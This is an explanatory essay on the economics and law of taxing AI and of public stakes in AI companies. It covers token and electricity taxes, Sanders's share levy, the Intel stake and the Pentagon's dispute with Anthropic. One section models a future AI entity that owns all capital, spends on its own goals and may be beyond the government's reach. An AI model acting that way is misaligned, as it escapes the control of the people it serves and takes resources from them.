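Taxing the normal return also penalises saving. At a return of 5 per cent a year, a dollar grows to $4.32 in thirty years. A 40 per cent tax on the return cuts that to $2.43, while a dollar spent today avoids the tax. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government can replace any such tax with a higher consumption tax and leave some people better off and nobody worse off. They would supplement consumption taxes with a tax on the normal return if consumption taxes had reached their practical limit and wealth was still very unequal.

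They would tax rent heavily at every stage. Land is the classic example, because taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. For AI they add radio spectrum, satellite orbits, datasets that nobody can reproduce, and monopoly profits. The windfall that owners of existing data centres get from local bans on new ones is also rent.

Rent is hard to identify in a company's accounts, even though it is easy to define. Suppose ten developers each invest $10 billion, nine fail, and the tenth takes in $100 billion. The survivor appears to have earned an enormous rent, but the ten together have only recovered their investment. If investors had expected a windfall tax to take most of the winnings, none of them would have invested.

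Economists have a solution in principle, a cash-flow tax, under which companies deduct all their investment at once, cannot deduct interest, and receive payments from the government for their losses. At a rate of 50 per cent, the treasury would pay each of the ten developers $5 billion when it invested and later collect $50 billion from the survivor. The treasury would raise nothing overall, which is the right result because the ten companies together earned no rent. But before it collected anything, it would have to pay $45 billion to the nine companies that failed.

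Existing corporate taxes partly resemble a tax on rent alone, meaning profit above the normal return on capital, because companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the normal return. Generous depreciation rules can even turn the tax on a debt-financed project into a subsidy. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government that can't distinguish rent from the normal return, and so must tax both at the same rate, should set a higher rate when rent makes up a larger share of the total.

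A tax on AI profits alone is also hard to apply to a company like Google, which earns money from many other things. Faivre and Cen mention requiring companies to put their AI business in a separate subsidiary, but companies would then have a strong incentive to book the profits in a different one. Some proposals avoid the problem by taking the public's portion in shares instead of cash.

### Compute and robots

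Compute and robots are capital goods that companies can make more of. A tax on owning them mostly falls on the normal return, so Korinek and Lockwood advise against it in the first stage. They compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, which would pay a great deal under such a tax, although the company had no say in the analysis. The argument is standard in public finance and long predates the AI industry.

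One reason not to tax business inputs is that the taxes pile up. Suppose a government charges 10 per cent on every sale. A cloud company sells compute worth $100 to a software firm for $110. The software firm adds $100 of its own work and sells the result to a bank for $231, and the bank adds another $100 and charges its customers $364.10. The government has collected $64.10 on $300 of production, more than 21 per cent. If one company had done all three jobs itself, it would have paid $30. The tax therefore encourages mergers in an industry that already has few owners. A value-added tax avoids this by refunding the tax that businesses pay on their inputs.

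Relocation is the other objection, since a company can train its model on servers elsewhere.

The best argument for a robot tax is that the tax system should treat workers and machines equally. Suppose a worker costs $100 in wages and $10 in payroll tax, and a machine does the same job for $105. The company buys the machine, even though the job now uses more resources. Taxing the machine would remove this bias. Replacing some of the payroll tax with a tax on consumption could also remove it, without requiring anyone to decide what counts as a robot.

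Korinek and Lockwood also acknowledge a different argument, from work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, that taxing machines which replace workers could push inventors towards machines which help them. Their case against robot taxes as a source of revenue doesn't refute this argument, which is about correcting the direction of invention. States have little experience with robot taxes. The South Korean policy which people call the first robot tax concerned a tax credit for investment in automation and didn't tax robots themselves. Faivre and Cen cite a study suggesting that the policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

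### Tokens

AI developers bill many of their customers by the token. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage surcharge on these customers' bills, which the developer would pay to the government. Only developers with revenue above a threshold would owe it, and only on sales to final consumers. Korinek and Lockwood approve of a token tax in this form because it amounts to a consumption tax.

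The government of the country where the customer lives would collect the tax. A developer couldn't avoid it by moving its servers, and a country with no data centres or developers of its own would still receive some revenue. But such a country may face pressure to drop the tax. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did on data protection.

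Only the developer knows for certain how many tokens a model has produced. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose that the cloud company running the model check the developer's count, in up to three steps. The company would first compare the count with its own records. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil taxation. As a last resort, outside auditors would examine how the model generated its output.

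A developer could defeat the first check by dividing the same text into tokens differently, by secretly running a cheaper model than the one it sold, or by using reasoning tokens that the auditor can't see. Irwin and colleagues describe the first two steps as unsolved problems, and the only one left requires developers to disclose trade secrets. It is hard to see why they still rate the tax as highly auditable. The cloud company is also a weak check when the developer owns it, as Google does.

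Some of these measures may be unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, the tax office mainly needs to see the bill, and sales-tax auditors already check bills. The number of tokens matters if the tax is a fixed amount per token, or if a company sells AI for a flat monthly fee or as part of a larger package.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing the number of calculations a model performs. If a developer makes its model twice as efficient, they point out, a tax on calculations falls by half even though the output is just as valuable. But models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also varies with the language, so Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different models and languages.

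A token tax on consumers would also have trouble raising much. For a 10 per cent tax to raise 1 per cent of American GDP, which is about $33 trillion, consumers would have to spend $3.3 trillion a year on AI services, roughly 15 per cent of all their spending. A general consumption tax covers AI services along with everything else consumers buy.

Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax that would soften the effects of automation, but it exempts businesses. A company that replaced its call centre with an AI model would therefore pay nothing. If the company ran an open model on its own machines, there would be no bill to tax, even without the exemption. Irwin and colleagues hope to close that gap with a registry of advanced chips. Faivre and Cen consider taxing companies' use of AI because that use displaces workers. Exempting businesses makes sense if the tax is meant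 to raise money without distorting production, but makes little sense if it is meant to slow the replacement of workers, so a legislature would have to choose between the two aims.

### Matching taxes to harms

Faivre and Cen start with the harms AI companies impose on others and look for something measurable that tracks each one. The table lists their main pairings of harm and measure, with a weakness of each.

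| Harm | Tax that might fit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lost payroll-tax revenue | A tax on companies' purchases of AI services, or on AI profits above a threshold | Companies can build their own AI or book the profits elsewhere |
| Strain on power and water supplies | A charge per kilowatt-hour or gallon | A gallon does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one |
| Market concentration | A tax on economic rent | Rent looks much like a reward for risk |
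| Misuse of very large models | A windfall tax on the largest developers | Safe and dangerous uses pay the same |
| Loss of privacy, discrimination | None | A price would suggest that companies may buy the right to do it |

Any tax specifically on AI needs a definition of AI, and Faivre and Cen consider most definitions fragile. A company that adapts someone else's model might or might not count as a developer. Electricity that powers a search engine might count as AI use if the results later help to train a model. Whatever definition a legislature chooses, companies will restructure to fall just outside it.

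Faivre and Cen suggest two ways around the problem. One is to tax companies that advertise their products as AI. This would at least discourage exaggeration, but a company could avoid the tax by changing its advertising. The other is to tax something an official can measure without deciding what counts as AI, such as electricity.

### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia took the second route. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) covers facilities that mainly store and process digital data, whether they train AI models or keep a bank's records. The tax applies from July 2026 to the end of June 2028. It entered the budget as a compromise. Governor Abigail Spanberger had opposed ending the sales-tax exemption for data centres before 2035 because, according to Kiplinger, she was concerned about the state's reputation as a stable place to invest. National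 Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) confirms that the exemption remains unchanged. Cardinal News' *General Assembly passes a budget consumption tax for data centers included* (2026) reports votes of 23 to 16 in the Senate and 71 to 22 in the House of Delegates.

The data center industry had long protected its tax breaks by threatening to build elsewhere. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* describes how Democrats in the state Senate bet that this threat had weakened because other states were considering restrictions. They won the vote, but whether they were right about the threat will depend on where companies build over the next few years. The tax expires after two years, so companies have little reason to decide quickly.

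The tax is well designed as a source of revenue because utilities already meter electricity and the charge appears as a line on the customer's bill. But it taxes a business input, so part of the cost will reach every company that rents a server in Virginia, including many that have nothing to do with AI.

The tax is much weaker as a way of correcting harm. Haner points out in *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal* that a data centre with its own generators pays the same rate as one that strains the public grid. The tax doesn't cover water. The revenue goes into the state's general fund, and the law reserves none of it for residents whose power bills have risen.

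The cap on revenue makes this worse, because the state refunds anything above $600 million a year to the operators in proportion to what they paid. The tax reaches that amount at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average draw of 6.2 gigawatts. If data centres used twice as much, they would put more strain on the grid, but refunds would cut the effective rate from 1.1 cents to 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour.

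Ohio has tackled part of the same problem without a tax. Its utilities commission makes large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the power capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. The rule raises nothing for the treasury, but is meant to keep other customers from having to pay for power lines and plants when a data centre uses less power than it asked for.

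### Taxing AI that keeps its own income

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, even a perfect consumption tax would raise little revenue, because people would consume only a small part of what the economy produced. The government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting from a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow.

In their model, a single AI entity owns all the capital. Each year it spends part of its resources on its own goals, and the government can't tax that part. The government takes a fraction *h* of what is left and gives it to people, who have no other income. If the year starts with *K* units of capital, and each unit becomes *g* units by the end of the year after the AI's spending, people consume *h* · *g* · *K* and (1 − *h*) · *g* · *K* is left as capital for the next year.

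Raising *h* increases consumption now and reduces it in every later year. Let *β* be the weight people give to next year compared with this one. If their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling is worth the same to them, total welfare varies with *h* as

ln *h*/(1 − *β*) + *β* ln(1 − *h*)/(1 − *β*)²

The first term is the gain from a larger share of each year's capital, and the second is the loss from slower growth. They balance at

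*h* = 1 − *β*

With *β* at 0.96, a common estimate, the best rate is 4 per cent. This rate depends only on human impatience, not on the AI's productivity or goals.

That simplicity comes from the logarithm. In a more general version, *σ* measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another, and the rate becomes

*h* = 1 − *β*^*σ* · *g*^(*σ* − 1)

The rate is about 11 per cent if *σ* is 0.5 and capital grows by 20 per cent a year before tax. People who expect to be much richer later gain less by waiting, so they should take more now. One reasonable change to an assumption nearly triples the rate, and neither figure is certain enough to write into law.

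Both rates are also higher than they sound, because the government applies them to the whole stock of capital every year, not just to profits. In the example with 20 per cent growth, a 4 per cent tax takes about a quarter of each year's growth, and an 11 per cent tax takes nearly two thirds.

The model assumes that the AI doesn't change its spending in response to the tax, that it can't move its capital abroad, and that its welfare doesn't count. It also assumes that the government can still make the AI pay, which is the most doubtful assumption because the AI owns everything. A government that did collect the tax would be a rentier state, funded by an asset instead of its people's work.

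Existing corporate taxes could be a starting point, since they already apply to legal entities that aren't people, but a legislature would have to remove the deductions that now exempt the normal return. Korinek and Lockwood reject taxes on compute and robots in the first stage, but these taxes become useful in the second because they fall on what the AI owns.

A government therefore needs to know which stage it is in, and the boundary isn't sharp. Korinek and Lockwood note that their second model also fits an economy where a few people own the AI industry and already have nearly everything they want to buy. Those owners would reinvest almost all their income, and a consumption tax would miss it, just as it would if the machines kept the income. So the case for taxing AI capital directly could arise while humans were still making all the decisions.

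## Public shareholding in AI companies

An owner who reinvests everything pays no consumption tax, and a company can reduce a profit tax by booking its profits in other countries. Both problems would be smaller for a government that owned shares in the company, because reinvested profits raise the value of the shares and shareholders have a claim on profits wherever the company books them. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Donald Trump and OpenAI all proposed some form of public shareholding in American AI companies, but their proposals would give the public very different rights.

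### What a share carries

An ordinary share entitles its owner to part of any dividend the company pays. The owner can also sell the share, or collect part of whatever remains if the company closes and pays its debts. Shareholders vote on who sits on the board and on major decisions such as mergers.

Companies and governments can separate a share's claims on income and assets from its vote. A non-voting share carries the claims but no vote. A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions but no meaningful claim on money. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) notes that the US government received a golden share in US Steel as a condition for letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. A profit tax works like a claim on income alone. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, the Treasury already has a larger claim on a developer's taxable profits than a 5 per cent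 shareholder would, but the tax gives it no vote and no shares to sell.

A developer can also promise income by contract. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers commit in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reach around 1 per cent of world output, or more than $1 trillion a year. Signing costs a developer little today because it will probably never owe anything. The commitment would be hard to enforce, because a company that owed the money would be far richer and more powerful than when it signed.

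### Sanders's levy

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June as bill S. 4825. It covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, large AI models or advanced robots. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of every class. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so a 10 per cent stake would shrink to 5 per cent. Founders couldn't keep control through shares with extra votes, because the Treasury would hold half of those too.

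The U.S. Senate text of the bill also taxes every later issue of shares, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax. For each share a company sold to an investor or gave to an employee, it would owe the fund another. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first levy and raises $10 billion by selling new shares at a fair price, so that it is now worth $110 billion. The public fund holds half of that, or $55 billion, although it put in nothing, and the new investors hold $10 billion. The earlier private owners are left with $45 billion, down from $50 billion.

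The levy is therefore also a 50 per cent charge on new share capital, which would give companies a reason to borrow instead of issuing shares. Under the cash-flow tax that economists favour, the treasury pays part of the cost of every investment. Sanders's fund would take part of the gains without paying any of the cost. This matters little for investments already made but a good deal for new ones. The threshold makes the problem worse for start-ups, since a company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing and one with $201 million would owe half its shares.

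Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. This would deal with the problem of companies booking AI profits in another subsidiary, because the separated company could not share directors with a non-AI company or lend to it. But 90 days is very little time to separate Google's models from the search engine that runs on them.

A new seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and appoint as many directors as those votes allowed. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority. It would need some private shareholders' support to pass one, but it would usually get it because they rarely all vote the same way. Its directors could put worker welfare, public safety, competition or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

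### OpenAI's fund and Trump's partnership

In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in a paper on industrial policy. In July, the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. According to The Decoder, the plan calls for every leading American developer to put 5 per cent of its shares into a common fund. The fund would be modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Tom's Hardware puts OpenAI's contribution at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's valuation in March.

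Trump's version is the vaguest. On 5 June he told reporters that making the public partners in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) contrasts the voluntary stakes Trump was discussing with Sanders's compulsory levy, and cites figures of 1 to 5 per cent from supporters in the industry. According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, the government could hold the shares in "Trump Accounts", its investment accounts for children, or in a sovereign wealth fund. Officials would find it hard to vote shares in children's accounts as a block, so the choice affects control as well as who gets the money.

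No terms from the talks had been published by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), which appeared at the end of August. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) indicates that in early July the White House had not yet discussed a stake with Anthropic, one of the largest developers, although the plan was for every developer to take part. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it becomes law first.

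### The Intel precedent

The federal government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for a 9.9 per cent stake, using money set aside for grants to the company. Intel's announcement described the holding as passive. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors, with limited exceptions, so it gained a claim on Intel's income and assets but very little say in how the company is run.

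The investment has done well so far. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 per cent, which would make the stake worth roughly $44 billion. Other chip shares had also risen, and one successful purchase is weak evidence that the next one will succeed. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so while the suspension lasts the government can turn its gain into cash only by selling shares.

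The government's stake in Intel is a weak precedent for taking shares in AI developers. With Intel, the government had grants to exchange for the shares, and the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law on semiconductor subsidies, gave it the authority to act. Axios expected a deal with the AI developers to need a new act of Congress.

| Arrangement | Claim on income | Claim on assets | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal profit tax | 21% of taxable profit | None | None |
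| Windfall clause | Part of extremely large profits | None | None |
| US Steel golden share | None | None | Veto over some decisions |
| Intel stake | Dividends on 9.9% | Shares the government can sell | Follows the board, with limited exceptions |
| OpenAI's plan | Dividends on 5% | 5% of each leading developer | Not announced |
| Trump's partnership | Not announced | Perhaps 1 to 5% | Not announced |
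| Sanders's bill | Dividends on 50% | 50%, but payouts may not require a sale | Full, with board seats |

### What a stake would pay

Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.75 trillion. The table shows what public stakes of two sizes would pay the roughly 342 million US residents if the fund distributed 4 per cent of its value each year.

| | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $87.5 billion | $875 billion |
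| Yearly payout at 4% | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
| Per resident | About $10 | About $102 |

Alaska's fund is a misleading guide to what Americans could expect. Fortune (2026) puts it at $91 billion, almost the same as the 5 per cent Anthropic stake in the table. But Alaska has only about 740,000 residents, so its fund holds about $123,000 for each of them, while the Anthropic stake comes to about $256 for each American. Alaska's dividend is also unsteady, falling from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

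Paying every American $1,000 a year at the same 4 per cent rate would take a fund of about $8.6 trillion. If the fund held only 5 per cent of each company, the companies would have to be worth a combined $171 trillion, about five times what the United States produces in a year.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, calculates a payment of more than $1,000 per person by assuming that the fund owns half the companies' shares and pays out 5 per cent of its value, or $350 billion, a year. The calculation is correct, but the bill forbids payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Because companies pay the same dividend on the half of the shares in private hands, they would have to pay out $700 billion in all to give the fund $350 billion. That is more than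 the roughly $630 billion in dividends that all the companies in the S&P 500 index paid in 2024.

Some of the chipmakers the bill covers are very profitable, but most developers are not. Lichtenberg cites internal projections that OpenAI would lose $14 billion in 2026, and puts Anthropic's annual revenue, before costs, at nearly $47 billion as of May. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI companies don't make a profit. The first cheques would probably be much smaller than $1,000, unless the commission used its votes to make companies pay out money they would otherwise invest.

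### How much AI income a broad transfer needs

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how capable AI must become before a government can pay for a large transfer to everyone. The benchmark is 11 per cent of GDP, or about $12,000 a year for each American adult. If *x* is the income from AI as a share of national output, *q* the fraction the public captures through taxes or shares, and *k* the fraction that goes on computing, safety and other costs, the government can afford a transfer *b* when

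*q*(1 − *k*)*x* ≥ *b*

Nayebi sets *q* at 14.5 per cent, the effective federal tax rate on corporate profits, and *k* at 60 per cent. AI income comes from a growth model:

*x* = (*γm*)^(1/*σ*) · (*Aκ*)^(1 − 1/*σ*)

Here *m* is the share of tasks that machines can do, set at 42 per cent, *γ* is how productive AI makes those tasks compared with earlier automation, and *A* is general productivity. The ratio of capital to yearly output, *κ*, is about 3.3, given that Americans save 22 per cent of output, capital wears out at 5.6 per cent a year and growth is 1.1 per cent. *σ* measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At the central value of 0.66 they substitute poorly, so work that only people can do remains valuable.

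Solving for *γ* gives the capability a country needs. Nayebi finds that the United States today needs 5.6 times the baseline, but would need 3.2 times if the public captured a third of AI income. For other countries, published tax rates serve as estimates of the share the public captures. The last column below follows directly from the first formula and is not in Nayebi's paper.

| Basis for public capture | Capture | Capability needed | AI income needed, as a share of output |
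|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, tax only | 9% | 7.7 times | 306% |
| United States | 14.5% | 5.6 times | 190% |
| Singapore, tax only | 17% | 5.0 times | 162% |
| Sweden | 20.6% | 4.4 times | 133% |
| Norway | 22% | 4.2 times | 125% |
| Japan | 29.7% | 3.5 times | 93% |
| One-third benchmark | 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |

AI income can't exceed 100 per cent of output, and the model has no foreign trade through which a country could earn more. Five of the seven thresholds are therefore impossible to reach. At America's present rate of capture and Nayebi's costs, no level of AI capability would generate enough income to pay for the transfer.

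In the model, raising capability (*γ*) while holding capital and labour fixed also reduces output, because *σ* is below 1. With half of all tasks automated, *σ* at 0.5 and one unit each of capital and labour, output falls from 2 to 0.8 when *γ* rises from 1 to 2. Better machines should not reduce output, so the capability figures are not reliable.

The first formula doesn't depend on any of this, and it supports Nayebi's main conclusion that capture matters as much as capability. It also shows that if the public owned 5 per cent of all AI companies on top of today's taxes, capture would rise from 14.5 to about 19 per cent. A holding of about 22 per cent would raise it to one third, and the half that Sanders proposes would raise it to 57 per cent. Each further increase helps less, which is why Nayebi sees no need for full state ownership.

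Deducting 60 per cent for costs is probably too pessimistic for a whole country, because one company's computing bill is another company's income, which the government can also tax. Without that deduction, the United States would need AI income equal to 76 per cent of output at the present capture rate, or 33 per cent at the one-third benchmark.

Nayebi also warns that headline tax rates understate the share of AI profits that the governments of Singapore and Abu Dhabi receive, because both own large investment funds. Singapore's government is allowed to spend up to half of the expected long-run return on its reserves, so it can share in AI profits without raising taxes.

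### Shares as insurance

Nobody knows how much income AI will produce or how much income workers will lose. Shares help with that uncertainty because they gain value when AI companies do, which may be when people most need other income. A profit tax also raises more when AI companies do well, but later legislatures have to keep it in force against an industry that may by then be much richer, while the public can keep shares it already owns without another vote. Some developers accept the argument. Anthropic and OpenAI have each proposed a sovereign wealth fund, and the findings in Sanders's bill quote both proposals.

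Public shareholding works as insurance only if the profits from AI go to the companies whose shares the public holds. Open models a few months behind the leading ones could force developers to cut prices until they earned little, even as AI replaced many workers. Most of the gain would then go to chipmakers, companies that use AI, or customers, and a 5 per cent stake in a few developers would pay almost nothing. Sanders's bill is better insurance because it includes chips, data centres and robots, though it leaves out banks and retailers that profit by replacing their staff with AI.

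### A public voice

Sanders wants the public to get votes as well as money from its shares. He told reporters that the public needs to be able "to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. A shareholder with half the votes could stop a product launch within days, without passing a law or proving harm in court. But the fund's votes would bind only the companies it partly owned, while a safety law can also cover foreign developers that sell in the country.

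David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called the plan nationalisation. He argued that it would speed up a fusion of corporations and government, and might leave the United States with a Chinese-style social credit system even if the country won the AI race. The fear has some basis in China, where state investments in AI companies often come with decision-making rights, according to the Congressional Research Service.

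Sanders's bill has safeguards against this. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, no more than four of its seven members could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would draw up every list of candidates, so a party that controlled both chambers would choose all of them, although Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan. The Supreme Court has narrowed the limits that Congress may place on presidential dismissals. If it struck down the limit in this bill, the president could control half the votes in every large American developer, which would make Sacks's objection much harder to answer.

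Voting shares would give officials power inside private AI companies. A fund with non-voting shares would mostly avoid that danger and still collect the income, but the public would then need another way to have a say in AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *Rewiring Democracy* (2025) for public AI, meaning models that public institutions build and run. An early example is Apertus, which Switzerland's public universities released in 2025. A public model gives citizens an alternative to private ones without giving officials that power, but it pays no dividends.

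### Is it expropriation?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil that the state already owned, while Sanders would take property from private shareholders. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) contrasts this with Sanders's reply that AI is a public resource too, because developers trained their models on books, songs and conversations without permission or payment.

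The reply supports paying someone, but it does not clearly support the payment proposed in the bill. People all over the world wrote the training data, but the bill would pay only Americans. It would also take the same half share from a developer that copied millions of books and a chipmaker that copied none.

A better reply compares the levy with a tax. A permanent 50 per cent tax on dividends would give the government the same income as owning half the shares, and shareholders would lose about as much when Congress announced it as they would from the levy. People who accept that Congress may impose such a tax can't reject the levy merely because it reduces private wealth. They can still object that the levy, unlike a tax, gives the government shareholder voting rights.

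The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and the Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer of shares under Sanders's bill. The bill calls the levy an excise tax on AI activity, which may help in court, but a judge could still decide that a tax payable only in new voting shares is a seizure. OpenAI's voluntary plan mostly avoids this problem, although a company's shareholders might object to giving away 5 per cent of it.

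### A regulator that profits from growth

A government that owns part of a company loses money when it restricts that company. If Anthropic were worth $1.75 trillion and delaying a new model cut that by a tenth, a 5 per cent stake would lose $8.75 billion and a 50 per cent stake $87.5 billion. This conflict could arise quickly. Axios reports that when OpenAI made its offer, the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. An investor in OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like an attempt to win favour with the administration.

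The conflict extends to competition. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, argues that a government with shares would protect established companies. Nayebi's paper illustrates the incentive with a standard formula for markets with few sellers, in which profit above the normal return is a share *θ*/*ε* of sales. Here *θ* is the sum of the squared market shares and *ε* is how strongly customers cut their purchases when prices rise. If *ε* is 2, a monopoly keeps 50 cents of each dollar of sales as extra profit, while four equal companies together keep 12.5 cents. If a government owned half the shares, breaking the monopoly into four equal companies would reduce its portion from 25 cents to about 6.

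Defenders of public shareholding can point out that taxes already create this conflict. At a 21 per cent tax rate, the government receives 21 cents of each dollar of a company's profit. A 5 per cent shareholding would add about 4 cents, its share of the 79 cents left after tax, and raise the government's total interest to only about 25 cents. Holding half the shares would raise it to about 60 cents, making the objection much stronger.

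Keeping the shareholder separate from the regulator would help in either case. Sanders's bill would give the shares to a commission and leave safety rules to other agencies. But Congress writes the laws that govern both, and its members would know that their voters' cheques depended on AI dividends.

### A bailout in disguise

Lichtenberg describes a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year as "a bailout in a blazer", citing OpenAI's projected losses and Elon Musk's xAI, which lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. It would be a bailout if the government bought new shares from a company that was running out of money, as it did with General Motors in 2009. The Treasury ended up with about 61 per cent of General Motors and had lost more than $10 billion when it sold its last shares in 2013. If developers gave their shares away or surrendered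 them under a levy, no public money would go in, so the description would not fit.

Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The government would lose no cash, since it would have invested none. But a fund holding half the shares would bear half of any fall in their value, and households would receive smaller payments.

The greater risk is that the government would later rescue a failing AI company. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) argues that the government would have a reason to make sure these companies never failed. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from using its own money to rescue an insolvent company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue from general taxation. Congress would be under more pressure to do so if every voter received a payment that depended on the company's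 survival.

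## Military command over AI: buying, compelling and excluding developers

Shares in a developer could give a government money and voting rights, but its armed forces need a working model and permission to use it. A state can buy the model on terms both sides accept, or compel the developer to supply it. If the developer refuses, the state can also exclude it from government work. Exclusion pressures the developer to give in and warns other companies, though it does not itself supply a model. In late February and early March 2026, the Pentagon negotiated with Anthropic over a contract, threatened to compel it, and then excluded it.

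### Buying

Buying has the firmest legal basis. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the US Supreme Court held that the government, like a private buyer, may choose whom it deals with and on what terms. Officials must still follow the procurement laws, and they may not drop a contractor merely to punish it for what it says about public affairs.

The main limit on buying is that the seller can refuse. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. The Pentagon found other suppliers and later gave Google new contracts.

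An AI developer can supply a model to an army and still refuse some uses of it. The developer usually licenses the model under a usage policy that still applies after delivery, and it can also train the model to decline certain tasks. A rifle manufacturer has no say in where soldiers fire its rifles, because the army owns the ones it buys.

### Compelling

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept orders for national defence and fill them before anyone else's. The Pentagon attaches this priority to hundreds of thousands of orders a year, most of them routine. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The act also protects companies that obey from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

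Some uses of the act against an AI developer would be fairly uncontroversial. If a developer were short of compute and sold the same model to banks and the Pentagon, the government could require it to serve the Pentagon first. The government could probably also make it accept a new order for a model it already sold, because the act's definition of materials includes products and technical information. The government could not use the act to seize the model's weights, because Congress let the original power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

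Cases are harder when the government orders something the developer does not sell. Under Commerce Department rules, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its ban on certain uses is a regular term of sale. The government could reply that the exception covers terms such as price and payment, and that a broader reading would let any company escape the act by writing restrictions into its contracts.

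If the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to remove a refusal trained into Claude, Anthropic could argue that this was an order for a new product. According to evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit, engineers can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a replacement. But Anthropic already makes a version of Claude for national security users, which weakens any claim that it doesn't adapt models for the military. It might also argue that making it train a model with different values would violate the First Amendment by compelling it to speak.

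Courts have become less willing to find sweeping new powers in old laws. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues against excluding Anthropic by citing a February 2026 Supreme Court decision that a law on economic emergencies did not allow the president to impose tariffs. A developer could equally cite that decision against an order to retrain a model. No court has ruled on these questions, because the Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the act against Anthropic.

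### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts what followed, on largely undisputed facts, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. While these limits were in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

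In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions as part of a deal to put Claude on a new military platform. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made this a general policy by ordering officials to include the words "any lawful use" in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

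Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to the two uses for different reasons. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance that AI makes possible. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons but not the objection to surveillance, which might grow stronger as models improve.

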